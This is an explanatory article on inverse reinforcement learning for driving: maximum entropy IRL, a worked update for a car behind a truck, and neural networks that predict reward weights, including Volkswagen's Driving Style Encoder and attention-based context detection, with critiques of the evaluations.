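# Learning drivers' reward functions with neural networks: adversarial and attention-based inverse reinforcement learning

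## What inverse reinforcement learning infers from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer people's goals from recordings of their behaviour. An IRL method looks for a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, under which the recorded behaviour scores highly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and an algorithm finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task where it may be difficult to write down exactly how a person trades one aim off against another.

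The usual plan is to give the inferred reward function to a motion planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed, and let the planner maximise it. Success has three parts: the car drives like the person in the recordings, an engineer can read the reward function and tell what it favours, and the reward still produces good driving when the road, the driver or the vehicle changes. Each part has to be checked separately, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

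### A car behind a slow truck

Suppose a car on a motorway has caught up with a slow truck. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the positions and speeds of the car, the truck and any traffic coming up in the passing lane. An *action* is the acceleration and steering the driver applies over the next fraction of a second. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. They cover both the physics of the car and the behaviour of other road users, since the truck may brake or the car behind may speed up.

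A *policy* is a rule that maps what the driver observes to an action, or to a distribution over actions. For example, "Stay two seconds behind the truck until the passing lane is clear, then pull out" is a policy. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. It might give a small reward for speed, a penalty for hard braking and a large penalty for a collision. The driver is assumed to maximise the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones reduced by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1.

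The discount factor γ affects whether a driver behind a truck will pass, because pulling out takes effort now and the reward comes later. With one-second steps, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 35% of its value if γ = 0.9 but only about 0.1% if γ = 0.5, which leaves the driver little reason ever to pass. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor together make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the car came to be behind the truck doesn't matter.

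### Writing the reward, copying the actions, inferring the reward

Writing a reward function by hand that makes a planner drive like a human is hard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that safety, progress and other objectives conflict, that a single number has to combine them, and that the right combination depends on the region, the weather and the kind of road. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight simple sanity checks, applied them to published reward functions for autonomous driving, and found near-universal flaws. Even when the form of the reward is sound, someone must set the weights. According to Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, motion-planning experts at Volkswagen do this by manual tuning, which is most tedious when one reward function must produce a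 humanlike style in every scenario.

*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning that trains a model on pairs of observations and human actions to predict the action from the observation. It doesn't use a reward. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) traces its use in driving from ALVINN, an early network that mapped camera images to steering, through NVIDIA's PilotNet to policies trained in the CARLA simulator.

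Its characteristic failure is *covariate shift*, in which small errors build up and take the imitating model into states absent from its training data. Suppose a cloned driver follows the truck slightly too fast. The gap shrinks to a distance the human never allowed, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover, and the next prediction is worse. Ross and Bagnell showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Roughly, this is because a longer drive has proportionally more moments at which the first mistake can happen, and each mistake can spoil proportionally more of what follows.

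PilotNet's training data included artificially shifted and rotated camera views to teach the network to recover from drift. Another method, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what they would have done in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the answers. This works well when an expert is available to label those states, but many driving datasets are fixed recordings without that option. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a study of cloning from fixed data, still treats drift away from the expert's states as a source of rapidly degrading predictions.

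IRL uses the recordings to infer the driver's preferences instead of copying the driver's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A policy trained by behavior cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no guidance for an intersection the expert never visited. An IRL method might instead learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference on any street. The textbook's second reason for learning preferences is that the expert's best actions may be wrong for a machine with different dynamics. A loaded van should not pull out from behind a truck at the same moment a sports car would, though the sports-car driver's dislike of tight gaps might still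 apply to it.

Economists had separately reached much the same idea. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that estimates people's preferences from their choices over time, and show that the two use closely related mathematics. Economists estimate these preferences to predict behavior under conditions with no precedent. One group estimated what Danish car owners value under a very high tax on new cars, then computed how they would behave under tax rates that Denmark had hardly tried. Similarly, a learned driving reward will carry over to new roads only if the method has found something that stays the same when conditions change.

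### Maximum entropy IRL

We can't simply solve for the reward, because many rewards fit the same driving (a reward of zero everywhere makes every drive optimal). Real drivers are also inconsistent, so often no sensible reward makes all of their choices optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by assigning a probability to every trajectory instead of requiring the recorded one to be optimal.

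The method starts from *features*, quantities an engineer chooses to measure along a trajectory, such as total delay or time spent close to other vehicles. Write f(τ) for the list of feature values of a trajectory τ, and θ for a list of weights, one per feature. Here the features are costs, so the reward of the trajectory is −θ·f(τ): multiply each feature by its weight, add up, change the sign. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average feature values seen in the recordings. Ziebart and colleagues take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible and so adds no preference that the data do not require. That distribution has the form

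p(τ) = exp(−θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(−θ·f) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises.

Fitting means choosing the θ that makes the recorded driving most probable. For one demonstrated trajectory with features f_demo, the log-likelihood is −θ·f_demo − ln Z(θ), and its gradient is

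E[f] − f_demo,

the features that the model expects on average minus the features that the person showed. If the model expects more closeness to other vehicles than the driver accepted, the weight on closeness goes up. (Rosbach and colleagues write the model with this minus sign. Ziebart and colleagues write exp(+θ·f), which flips the sign of the weights and of the gradient and changes nothing else.)

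At the optimum, the model's features match the driver's. If the driver's true reward is a weighted sum of these features, the model scores exactly as well as the driver under that reward, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng had already noted that their own algorithm performs close to the expert's level even though it may never recover the expert's reward. A model can therefore drive as well as the demonstrator with the wrong weights, so good imitation is weak evidence that the learned weights reflect what the driver cares about.

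Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on route choice, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually driven. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%.

### One update by hand

The driver behind the truck has three options, each scored from 0 to 1 on two features, closeness to other vehicles and delay. The weights start equal, at θ = (1, 1).

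| Trajectory | Closeness | Delay | θ·f | exp(−θ·f) | Probability | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow at a distance | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.301 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Pass | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.449 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Tailgate | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.202 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The fifth column adds up to 0.952, which is Z. Dividing each entry in the column by Z gives the probabilities. With these weights, passing has the highest probability under the model.

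The recorded driver follows, so f_demo = (0.2, 1.0). The model's expected closeness is 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.47 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 1.0, or about 0.56, and its expected delay is about 0.54. The gradient is therefore about (0.36, −0.46), because this driver accepted less closeness and more delay than the model predicted. A step of size 1 along the gradient moves the weights to about (1.36, 0.54). The new weights raise the probability of following to 0.43, making it the most likely option.

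Taking more gradient steps shows why one recording is not enough. Following has the longest delay of the three, so the delay part of the gradient is negative at every step and the weight on delay keeps falling. By the third step the weight is below zero, so the fitted reward increases with delay. One person staying behind one truck doesn't justify that conclusion. Demonstrations from many scenes, including some where the same person passes, raise the weight again, and practitioners usually also add a penalty on large weights.

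### Too many trajectories to add up

Z is easy to compute with three options, but a five-second plan in steps of a tenth of a second contains 50 decisions, and just three choices at each give about 7 × 10²³ trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every trajectory by using a recursive calculation that passes backwards and then forwards through the road network, totalling the contributions state by state. This requires a finite list of states, which their road network provided with its roughly 300,000 segments. Rawat and Rust cite later route-choice work on Google Maps that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But second-by-second driving has continuous positions, speeds and steering angles, so it has no finite list of states for the calculation to use.

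The common solution is to sample trajectories. In each *planning cycle*, the Volkswagen planner generates options, scores them and chooses the best. It chains together sampled accelerations and wheel angles to produce about 4,000 *candidate trajectories*, each a possible short-term path and speed profile. (Rosbach and colleagues call these "policies", which conflicts with the usual meaning.) The sum over these candidates replaces the sum over all possible trajectories. The candidate closest to what the human did serves as the demonstration, and the update is then the same as in the example above, with 4,000 rows and 12 features. Starting from an expert's hand-tuned weights, this training reduced the distance between the planner's chosen trajectory and the human's by 22% on a straight test segment, but by only 4% on a curvy one.

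With sampling, the model's probabilities depend on which trajectories the sampler produces. Suppose it produces two nearly identical passing trajectories in the truck example. The second adds another 0.449 to the sum, and the model's probability of passing rises from 0.47 to 0.64, although neither the road nor the driver has changed. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, correct for this by dividing the space of feature values into bins and resampling until each bin holds roughly the same number of trajectories. The amount of computation also remains an objection. *DriveMLP* (2026) calls maximum entropy IRL computationally prohibitive at the scale of nuPlan, a large benchmark for driving planners, and trains instead with a fixed reward for staying near the expert's trajectory.

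### Personal and shared rewards on a Los Angeles highway

Wu and colleagues fitted one reward to all their drivers and stated that the result is an average. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined what averaging loses. Their data come from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle tracks, and cover fifteen minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. They picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, and fitted a separate linear reward to each. For comparison, they fitted one shared reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles.

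The features are speed, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), risk from the vehicle in front, risk from the vehicle behind, collision, and the braking the driver's manoeuvre forces on others. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at a large penalty and learned the other weights. For each five-second scene, they generated about 30 candidate trajectories by combining target speeds with target lanes, and simulated how nearby traffic would respond to each. Their error measure is the distance between the human driver's final position and the closest endpoint among the three most probable candidates.

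The average error on test clips was 2.07 m with personal rewards and 2.68 m with the shared reward, compared with 4.50 m for a pair of standard traffic-simulation formulas and 4.99 m for assuming constant speed. Drivers therefore seem to differ in ways that a few weights can capture. Most put heavy weight on risk in front and behind, but they varied more in how they valued speed, comfort and the inconvenience they caused to others.

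The advantage may be overstated. Each vehicle was in view for 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut that into 50 clips of five seconds, so the clips must overlap heavily. They randomly assigned 35 clips to training and 15 to testing. A personal reward was therefore tested largely on seconds of driving that had also been used to train it, which was mostly not true of the shared reward. The comparison with the simulation formulas also favors the learned rewards, because the formulas produce a single trajectory while the learned rewards are scored on the best of three.

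Another of their experiments is a better test of changed conditions. The main results rely on recorded tracks for the surrounding vehicles, which a car on the road would not have in advance. When a forecast replaced the recordings, the personal error rose to 2.32 m, and the shared error rose less, to 2.72 m. The personal rewards were still more accurate but were more sensitive to the change. None of these experiments was a *closed-loop test*, in which the model's own actions determine its next input. Huang and colleagues leave open whether their rewards, which were fitted only to rank a set of candidates, could be used to train a driving policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

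### What a linear reward can express

A linear reward is easy to interpret because the ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature the driver would trade for another. After the update behind the truck, the weights of 1.36 and 0.54 mean that the driver would accept about 2.5 units of delay to avoid one unit of closeness. Ziebart and colleagues could convert their taxi drivers' weights into seconds. Each additional road segment on a route, for example, counted as 1.4 seconds on top of everything else. An engineer can judge whether such a number is plausible and change it by hand. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, describe a field split between rule-based planners, which people can inspect but which often fail in complex traffic, and learned planners, which adapt better but are opaque. A linear reward fitted by IRL has some of the advantages of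 both. The interpretation is only as good as the features, though, and it depends on their units. Huang and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the dataset, so the same driver could get different weights in different datasets.

The same simplicity makes a linear reward rigid. In the table above, tailgating is worse than passing on both features, so no positive weights can make it the preferred option. The model can only treat habitual tailgating as noise or fit a negative weight, which would imply that the driver enjoys closeness or delay. The real reason might be a reluctance to change lanes, which neither feature measures. A weighted sum also penalizes each extra unit of closeness equally, whether the gap is comfortable or nearly gone, unless the feature itself is defined to be nonlinear. The trade-off between closeness and delay also stays fixed when the situation changes,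 although a driver who tolerates a short gap in a traffic jam may hate it at full speed. Weights that vary with the situation are one answer.

Huang and colleagues list fixed weights and hand-made features among the limits of their study, and suggest using a neural network to compute the reward directly from raw sensor data. They say they did not use one because, although a network can express far more, it may be harder to interpret and may generalise less well.

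## Reward weights that change with the driving situation

Drivers don't seem to trade one feature off against another at the same rate on every road. *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of lane-centring, which matters on a straight road but should count for less in a sharp bend. Moving off the lane centre in a curve can reduce sideways acceleration, as Rosbach explains in the doctoral thesis *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* (2024).

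That alone doesn't rule out fixed weights. If sideways acceleration is one of the features, the reward already gives some credit for cutting the bend. Fixed weights fail only when two scenes call for incompatible rates of exchange, as in this invented example:

| Scene | Option | Offset from lane centre (m) | Sideways acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | Stay centred | 0 | 3.0 |
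| Sharp bend | Cut the bend | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Straight road, after passing a parked car | Return to the centre at once | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Straight road, after passing a parked car | Drift back slowly | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the driver cuts the bend, accepting 0.5 m of offset to avoid 0.4 m/s² of acceleration, the weight on offset must be less than 0.8 times the weight on acceleration. If the same driver returns at once on the straight road, accepting 0.4 m/s² of acceleration to avoid 0.3 m of offset, the weight on offset must be more than 1.33 times the weight on acceleration. No fixed pair of positive weights satisfies both conditions, and equal weights predict the wrong choice in both scenes.

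An engineer could fix this with a better feature, such as an offset that counts for less on sharper curves. But Rosbach considers such situation-dependent features hard to define by hand and prefers to vary the weights of a large set of basic features. Fixed weights are still used for narrower tasks. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits one set of weights by maximum entropy IRL over a planner's candidate trajectories. It also forbids negative weights, which rules out results like the driver behind the truck who appeared to prefer delay.

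### Labelled situations and clusters

The simplest way to vary the weights is to sort the recordings by situation and fit a linear reward to each group. Rosbach and colleagues at Volkswagen did this in *Driving with Style*, with one reward for a straight segment and another for a curvy one. Before any training, the expert's general-purpose weights suited the straight segment better than the curvy one. Training from random weights reduced the distance between the planner's chosen path and the human's by 73% on the straight test segment and 43% on the curvy one, so the team could learn a reward for each kind of road without starting from an expert's weights.

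With labelling, engineers have to list the situations in advance, and the car has to recognise which one it is in before it can pick a reward. It's also unclear how finely to divide the driving. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes methods that learn one objective function per scenario. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) instead fits weights to a single instant, to capture momentary lapses of judgement. Such weights may help explain a manoeuvre afterwards, but a planner needs weights before it chooses a manoeuvre.

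Clustering removes the need for labels during training. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) grouped unlabelled demonstrations, produced under different objectives, by the reward that best explained each one. They used *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between guessing which group each demonstration belongs to and refitting the groups. They tried the method on a human driver in a simple highway simulator.

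In the version that Rosbach and colleagues built for their planner, an engineer chooses the number of clusters. Each cluster c has its own weights θ_c and a prior probability ψ_c, the share of the driving that it accounts for. The expectation step computes the probability that a demonstration belongs to cluster c:

β_c = ψ_c · p(demonstration | θ_c) / Σ_j ψ_j · p(demonstration | θ_j).

The maximisation step sets each ψ_c to the average of β_c over the demonstrations. It then updates each θ_c with the usual maximum entropy gradient, multiplied by β_c. For example, if two clusters are equally common and a recorded bend has probability 0.30 under the first cluster's reward and 0.05 under the second's, then β is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86, for the first cluster and about 0.14 for the second. The recording mostly changes the first cluster's weights, and the two rewards diverge until each fits a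 different kind of driving.

On the road there is no human demonstration from which to compute β, so Rosbach and colleagues use the planner's own best trajectory under the last reward instead. They use the resulting probabilities to mix the clusters' rewards for the next planning cycle. This could perpetuate errors, because if the last reward was wrong for the situation, the trajectory it favoured will tend to look typical of the wrong cluster and so count as evidence for that cluster. The number of clusters is another limit, although other researchers have used models that infer it from the data.

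### A network that outputs the reward itself

A neural network can replace the list of situations with a continuous mapping. It can compute either the reward itself or the weights that a linear reward applies to named features.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) trains a network to map the features of each grid cell directly to that cell's reward. Each training update first solves the whole planning problem under the current rewards to compute the expected number of visits to each cell. The gradient with respect to a cell's reward is the demonstrator's visit count minus this expected count. The update then uses backpropagation, the standard method for computing how each network parameter affects the output, to adjust the parameters so that cells the demonstrator visited more than expected gain reward.

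The experiments used toy problems and synthetic demonstrations, but they clearly show a limit of linear rewards. In one experiment, each cell of a grid is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its neighbourhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of the colours can't reproduce this, because the reward rises and then falls as the number of blue cells grows. Given 128 demonstrations, the network reconstructed the pattern accurately, while linear maximum entropy IRL did much worse. On an easier benchmark, the network needed more demonstrations than the best existing nonlinear method to perform as well.

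Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) moved to real driving in *Watch This*. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart more than 120 km along walkways and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, producing over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 m each. The network turned laser scans into a map of costs (negative rewards) covering a 25 m square, divided into cells 25 cm wide. Its inputs for each cell were the average height of the laser points, how much their height varied, and whether the cell was visible to the scanner.

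Paths sampled from the best network's map were closer to the human paths than those from a hand-designed map, with average distance scores of 0.200 and 0.284 respectively. With the threshold set so that neither map accepted a colliding path, the network's map rejected 21% of the paths that people had driven, while the hand-designed map rejected 44%. The comparison may overstate the network's advantage, because Wulfmeier and colleagues randomly divided overlapping trajectories between the training and test sets, so some test paths probably cover some of the same ground as training paths.

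They also tried data from a laser scanner tilted out of alignment. An error of as little as one degree can make flat ground look like an obstacle. The hand-designed map rejected 97% of the drivable paths, compared with 53% for a network trained on such data. The network had usefully adapted to the quirks of its sensor, but this is also a reason to expect trouble if someone moves it to a vehicle whose sensors have different quirks.

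The cost map covers only static surroundings, and a later stage of planning handles speed. Because the map assigns costs only to locations, it can't distinguish a smooth pass through a place from a jerky one, which is a large limitation for modeling driving style.

### How the Driving Style Encoder predicts weights

The Driving Style Encoder keeps the linear reward −θ·f from maximum entropy IRL and uses a network to predict the weights θ. All candidate trajectories in a planning cycle are scored with the same weights, which may change in the next cycle. Because the reward is linear, each candidate's score is still a sum of contributions from named features, although this does not establish that an engineer can interpret the system as a whole.

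The sampling planner first builds candidate trajectories in layers. It simulates the car's motion under many sampled actions in parallel on a graphics processor, then samples again from the states it reaches. Rosbach gives an example with four time layers that extend 6.4 seconds ahead. Without pruning, the number of states would multiply at every layer, so the planner discards redundant states that have low value under the current reward and tries to keep a variety of manoeuvres. The remaining trajectories include lane changes, swerves and emergency stops, without anyone having to program each as a separate behaviour. The planner then chooses the candidate with the highest reward that satisfies separate safety constraints.

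While it simulates each candidate, the planner adds up 15 hand-made features along the path, discounting later values:

- Seven describe motion: forward speed, acceleration and jerk, sideways acceleration and jerk, sideways overshooting, and delay in changing lanes.
- Four describe the road: distance from the centreline, direction, proximity to objects, and curbs.
- Four help to choose between whole manoeuvres: the class of the final state, the room to manoeuvre, the direction at the end, and a minimum of progress.

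Eight more numbers give the actions, as steering angles and accelerations at fixed points along the candidate. So the network receives 23 numbers for each candidate, or about 115,000 in a cycle with about 5,000 candidates.

The thousands of candidate trajectories contain a good deal of information about the road. Near a sharp bend, nearly every fast candidate has high sideways acceleration or leaves the lane, while on an empty straight, many fast candidates do neither. The network can infer the situation from such patterns without a label such as "bend".

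The network first applies *one-dimensional convolutions*, which slide small learned filters along a list of numbers and respond to patterns among neighbouring entries. The filters run along each candidate's list, where they pick up relations between its actions and the resulting features. They don't run across candidates, because the candidates have no natural order. Five blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a layer that averages neighbouring values, condense the input. Eight fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, then combine the candidates and produce 15 weights. The output layer has no activation function, so the architecture allows negative weights.

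Training needs no examples of correct weights, which is fortunate, since nobody knows them. The chain rule connects the human's path to the network's parameters, written Θ:

∂L/∂Θ = (E[f] − f_demo) · ∂θ/∂Θ.

The first factor is the maximum entropy gradient from the truck example, now for 15 weights. A step along it changed the weights directly in that example, but here it changes Θ, so that the network outputs different weights for that set of candidates. The second factor, which backpropagation computes, is the effect of each network parameter on each weight. Using a network can avoid the conflict between the bend and the straight road. With a single θ, one scene lowers the weight on offset and the other raises it, so the two changes partly cancel. A network can output a different weight for each scene, provided that their candidates look different enough.

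IRL methods ordinarily have to solve the planning problem again after every change in the reward. Rosbach and colleagues avoid this by running the planner once over the recordings, with random weights, and storing each cycle's candidates in a buffer along with their features, actions and distances to the human's path. Training then shuffles the stored cycles and goes through them repeatedly, which takes much less computation than replanning. A drawback is that the random weights also influenced the pruning, and hence which candidates the buffer contains. In *Driving with Style*, demonstrations from a buffer made with expert weights were on average 7% closer to the human's path than those from a buffer made with random weights.

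When the car is driving, the network computes weights from one cycle's candidates and the planner uses them in the next cycle. In training, the gradient is computed by applying the weights to the same cycle they came from. The planner runs about five cycles a second, so this mismatch is small unless the scene changes abruptly. To smooth the transitions, the planner averages the weights from a fixed number of recent cycles, which adds further delay. If the average covers five cycles, a weight that should drop at the start of a bend takes about a second to drop fully.

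Rosbach notes that all the states explored in a cycle share the same weights. This further limits how closely the weights can follow the road. At 50 km/h, a 6.4-second plan covers almost 90 metres, enough to include a straight stretch and the bend after it. The network has to output one lane-centring weight for both.

Two other methods change the weights with the situation, as the Driving Style Encoder does, but do not infer them from how a person drove. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to vary seven cost weights of a racing controller around a simulated lap of Monza. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model reads a description of the scenario and sets each weight to a whole number from 0 to 10.

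### The Hamburg experiment

Rosbach and colleagues tested the encoder on recordings from the streets around Hamburg's exhibition and congress centres. A prototype vehicle recorded three human drives over the route. They divided the route into training and test segments with four types of situation: sharp turns, lane following, traffic lights where the car stops and starts, and traffic lights where it also turns. The recordings total about 15 minutes of driving, or roughly 5,000 planning cycles.

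The experiment ran without predicting how other objects would move, so it provides little evidence about following a truck or merging into a gap. The tests also replayed recorded drives and returned the simulated car to the human's position after every planning cycle, so a poor choice in one cycle couldn't lead to a worse position in the next. Because the tests were not closed-loop, they can't reveal covariate shift.

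The measure during training was expected distance. The planner computes how far each candidate path departs from the human's in position and heading, then averages these distances, weighting each by the candidate's probability under the learned reward. Over 143 passes through the training data, expected distance fell by 78% with the network, 74% with clustered rewards and 60% with a single linear reward.

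These percentages are only weak evidence that the network is better. They come from the training data, where a more flexible model has an advantage, and each measures improvement from that model's own starting point. The network and the clusters both began with a high expected distance because their initial weights were random. With made-up numbers, a model that starts at 0.25 and improves by 78% ends at 0.055, while one that starts at 0.15 and improves by 60% ends at 0.060. The gap between 78% and 60% would then come mostly from the different starting points.

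The test segments are more informative. The measure there was the average distance between the planner's single best candidate and the human's path. The linear rewards also had an advantage in this comparison, because Rosbach and colleagues trained a separate one for each type of situation and used the matching one on each segment.

| Test segment | Planning cycles | Network compared with clustered rewards | Network compared with the linear reward for that situation |
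|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp turns | 187 | 21% closer to the human | About the same |
| Stop, start and turn | 232 | 21% closer to the human | About the same |
| Stop and start | 217 | About the same | 13% closer to the human |
| Lane following | 224 | Further from the human | Further from the human |

In the first three segments, the network matched or beat rewards that relied on someone labelling the situation. This is the best evidence for predicting weights, and it required only a quarter of an hour of driving. The test was still small, with four segments totalling 860 cycles, or about two and a half minutes, on parts of the same route that supplied the training data. The comparison by segment also omits a single linear reward trained on all four situations, so the evidence against one fixed set of weights comes mainly from the training figures.

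Lane following is the easiest of the four situations, but the network did worst there relative to the other methods. Its predicted weights varied a lot from cycle to cycle although the task hardly changed. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the other methods' better results to a strong prior for lane following in the clustered rewards and to overfitting in the linear one. Overfitting is a strange explanation for a good result on a test segment, and the thesis gives a simpler one, that constant weights produce the steady behaviour lane following requires. Rosbach and colleagues also count the network's similar average distance across all four segments in its favour, though some of that similarity comes from its poor result on lane following.

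The weights vary partly because training treats each planning cycle as a separate problem and never penalises a network for giving very different weights to two nearly identical consecutive moments. Averaging over recent cycles smooths out some of the variation, but it smooths just as much at the entrance to a bend, where the weights should change quickly, as on an empty straight. The team's next network learned from the sequence of cycles how much each recent prediction should count.

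## Attention networks that detect a change of driving context

When a network's predicted reward weights change from one planning cycle to the next, either the driving task has changed or the predictions are noisy. The first case is a *context switch*, after which a different set of reward weights best explains the driving. The Volkswagen team's next network handles these switches with *attention*, learned weights that determine how much each input counts.

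### What counts as a context switch

The definition needs a restriction, because a reward that may change at every moment can explain any behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) show in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that any behaviour is optimal under the maximum entropy model if the reward for each action at each time step is the logarithm of that action's probability, but this reward only restates the behaviour.

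Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the reward with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task. It extends each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain everything in it, then places a switch. They proved that this gives the smallest possible number of switches. The algorithm needs a finite list of states, known dynamics and an estimate of the demonstrator's action probabilities, and they tested it only on small grid worlds. It is therefore more useful here as a definition than as a tool for motorway recordings.

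A driver can change manoeuvre without a context switch. With the weights fitted earlier to the driver behind the truck, 1.36 on closeness and 0.54 on delay, following has a penalty of 0.81 and passing has a penalty of 0.92, so the driver follows. If the passing lane then clears and the closeness of a pass drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the penalty for passing falls to 0.65 and the driver pulls out. The scene has changed, but the driver still weighs closeness against delay in the same way. A context switch would change that weighting, as when a driver tolerates shorter gaps after joining a traffic jam.

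A context switch in the fitted weights may come from a missing feature, even if what the driver cares about has not changed. In the earlier example of the bend and the parked car, a better feature could have removed the need for different weights.

A change of driver also changes the best-fitting weights, but it happens only between recordings. *HAD-Gen* (2025), a method for generating simulated traffic, groups vehicles by driving style and fits one maximum entropy reward to each group, so each vehicle keeps the same reward for its whole trajectory.

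In *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) model a driver's long-term habits separately from their current circumstances. They recorded thirty people driving twenty scenarios in the CARLA simulator and trained a network to summarise each person's habits in a list of numbers. For short-term needs, a language model proposes weights on safety, efficiency and comfort based on a description of the scene and an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". Because the weights come from the language model, they are not evidence of how people's own weights vary. Still, a model fitted to several drivers at once needs to separate habits from circumstances in some way, or it may attribute a difference between two drivers to the roads they drove on.

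### Steady through a lane change, quick at a stop sign

Lane changes take much longer than planning cycles. *In-depth Analysis of Durations of Discretionary Lane Changes on Freeway* (Li, Yang and Pan, 2021) used drone recordings of German motorways to time 2,905 lane changes by cars. Changes to the left took 7.6 seconds on average, and changes to the right took 7.8 seconds. For cars travelling below 72 km/h, the averages were 8.2 and 8.7 seconds. The Volkswagen planner runs four to five cycles a second, so it would replan about 40 times during one of these slower lane changes.

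The reward weights have to stay fairly steady through all 40 cycles. Halfway through the lane change, the car is as far from a lane centre as it will get. If the predicted weight on lane-centring jumps up in one cycle and down in the next, the best candidate trajectory may lead back to the old lane and then towards the new one.

At a stop sign, the weights have to change quickly. With the plain average that Rosbach and colleagues used in the Driving Style Encoder, the weights take about 2.1 seconds to change completely if the average covers ten cycles. In that time, a car at 70 km/h travels about 41 metres. A shorter average responds sooner but lets through more noise, so no single length suits both the lane change and the stop sign.

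In *Planning on the fast lane*, Rosbach, Li and colleagues (2020) let a network learn from the driving itself how fast the weights should change, rather than labelling changes of context in advance. Such labelling is difficult in practice because, as Rosbach notes in the doctoral thesis, situations and their corresponding tasks blend into each other, so it's hard to tell when a new one arises.

### Which trajectories describe the scene

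Like the Driving Style Encoder, the network takes the planner's candidate trajectories as input. There are about 2,500 per cycle, each described by 40 numbers. These include the 15 reward features, the actions, and the candidate's sideways offset, heading and progress along the route at evenly spaced times.

Many of the candidates are swerves or sudden stops that no human would choose, and they add noise to the network's representation of the scene. They also make the network larger, because the fully connected layers of the Driving Style Encoder take in all the candidates together, and the number of parameters grows with the number of candidates. The size would be a particular problem for a network that has to process ten cycles in a row, because each cycle contains 100,000 numbers.

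*Trajectory attention* reduces those 100,000 numbers to a *context vector* of 256 (the paper calls it "policy attention", with "policy" again meaning a candidate trajectory). It works in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers condense the 2,500 candidates into 312 entries, or about one for every eight candidates. Each entry i is a list of 256 numbers, z_i.
2. A second, smaller network computes a score e_i for each entry.
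3. A *softmax* turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1: a_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j).
4. The context vector is the weighted sum Σ_i a_i z_i.

Suppose there are only three entries, for smooth passes, staying in the lane and swerves towards the kerb, with scores of 2, 1 and −2. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the swerves contribute almost nothing to the context vector. Fully connected layers then convert the context vector into 15 reward weights for the cycle.

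Attention affects only how much each candidate trajectory influences the network's summary of the scene. The planner still uses the predicted reward to score every candidate, including those with low attention weights, and the maximum entropy gradient is still computed over the full set.

The training signal is the same as before, but backpropagation now also adjusts the attention scores, so no one has to specify which trajectories to attend to.

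Rosbach and colleagues also tried an additional loss that uses each candidate's distance from the demonstrated path to push attention towards trajectories close to that path. The labels take little effort to obtain because they come from the recorded positions. To compute this loss, the team sorts the candidates by progress along the route, so that a given place in the list has a similar meaning in every cycle.

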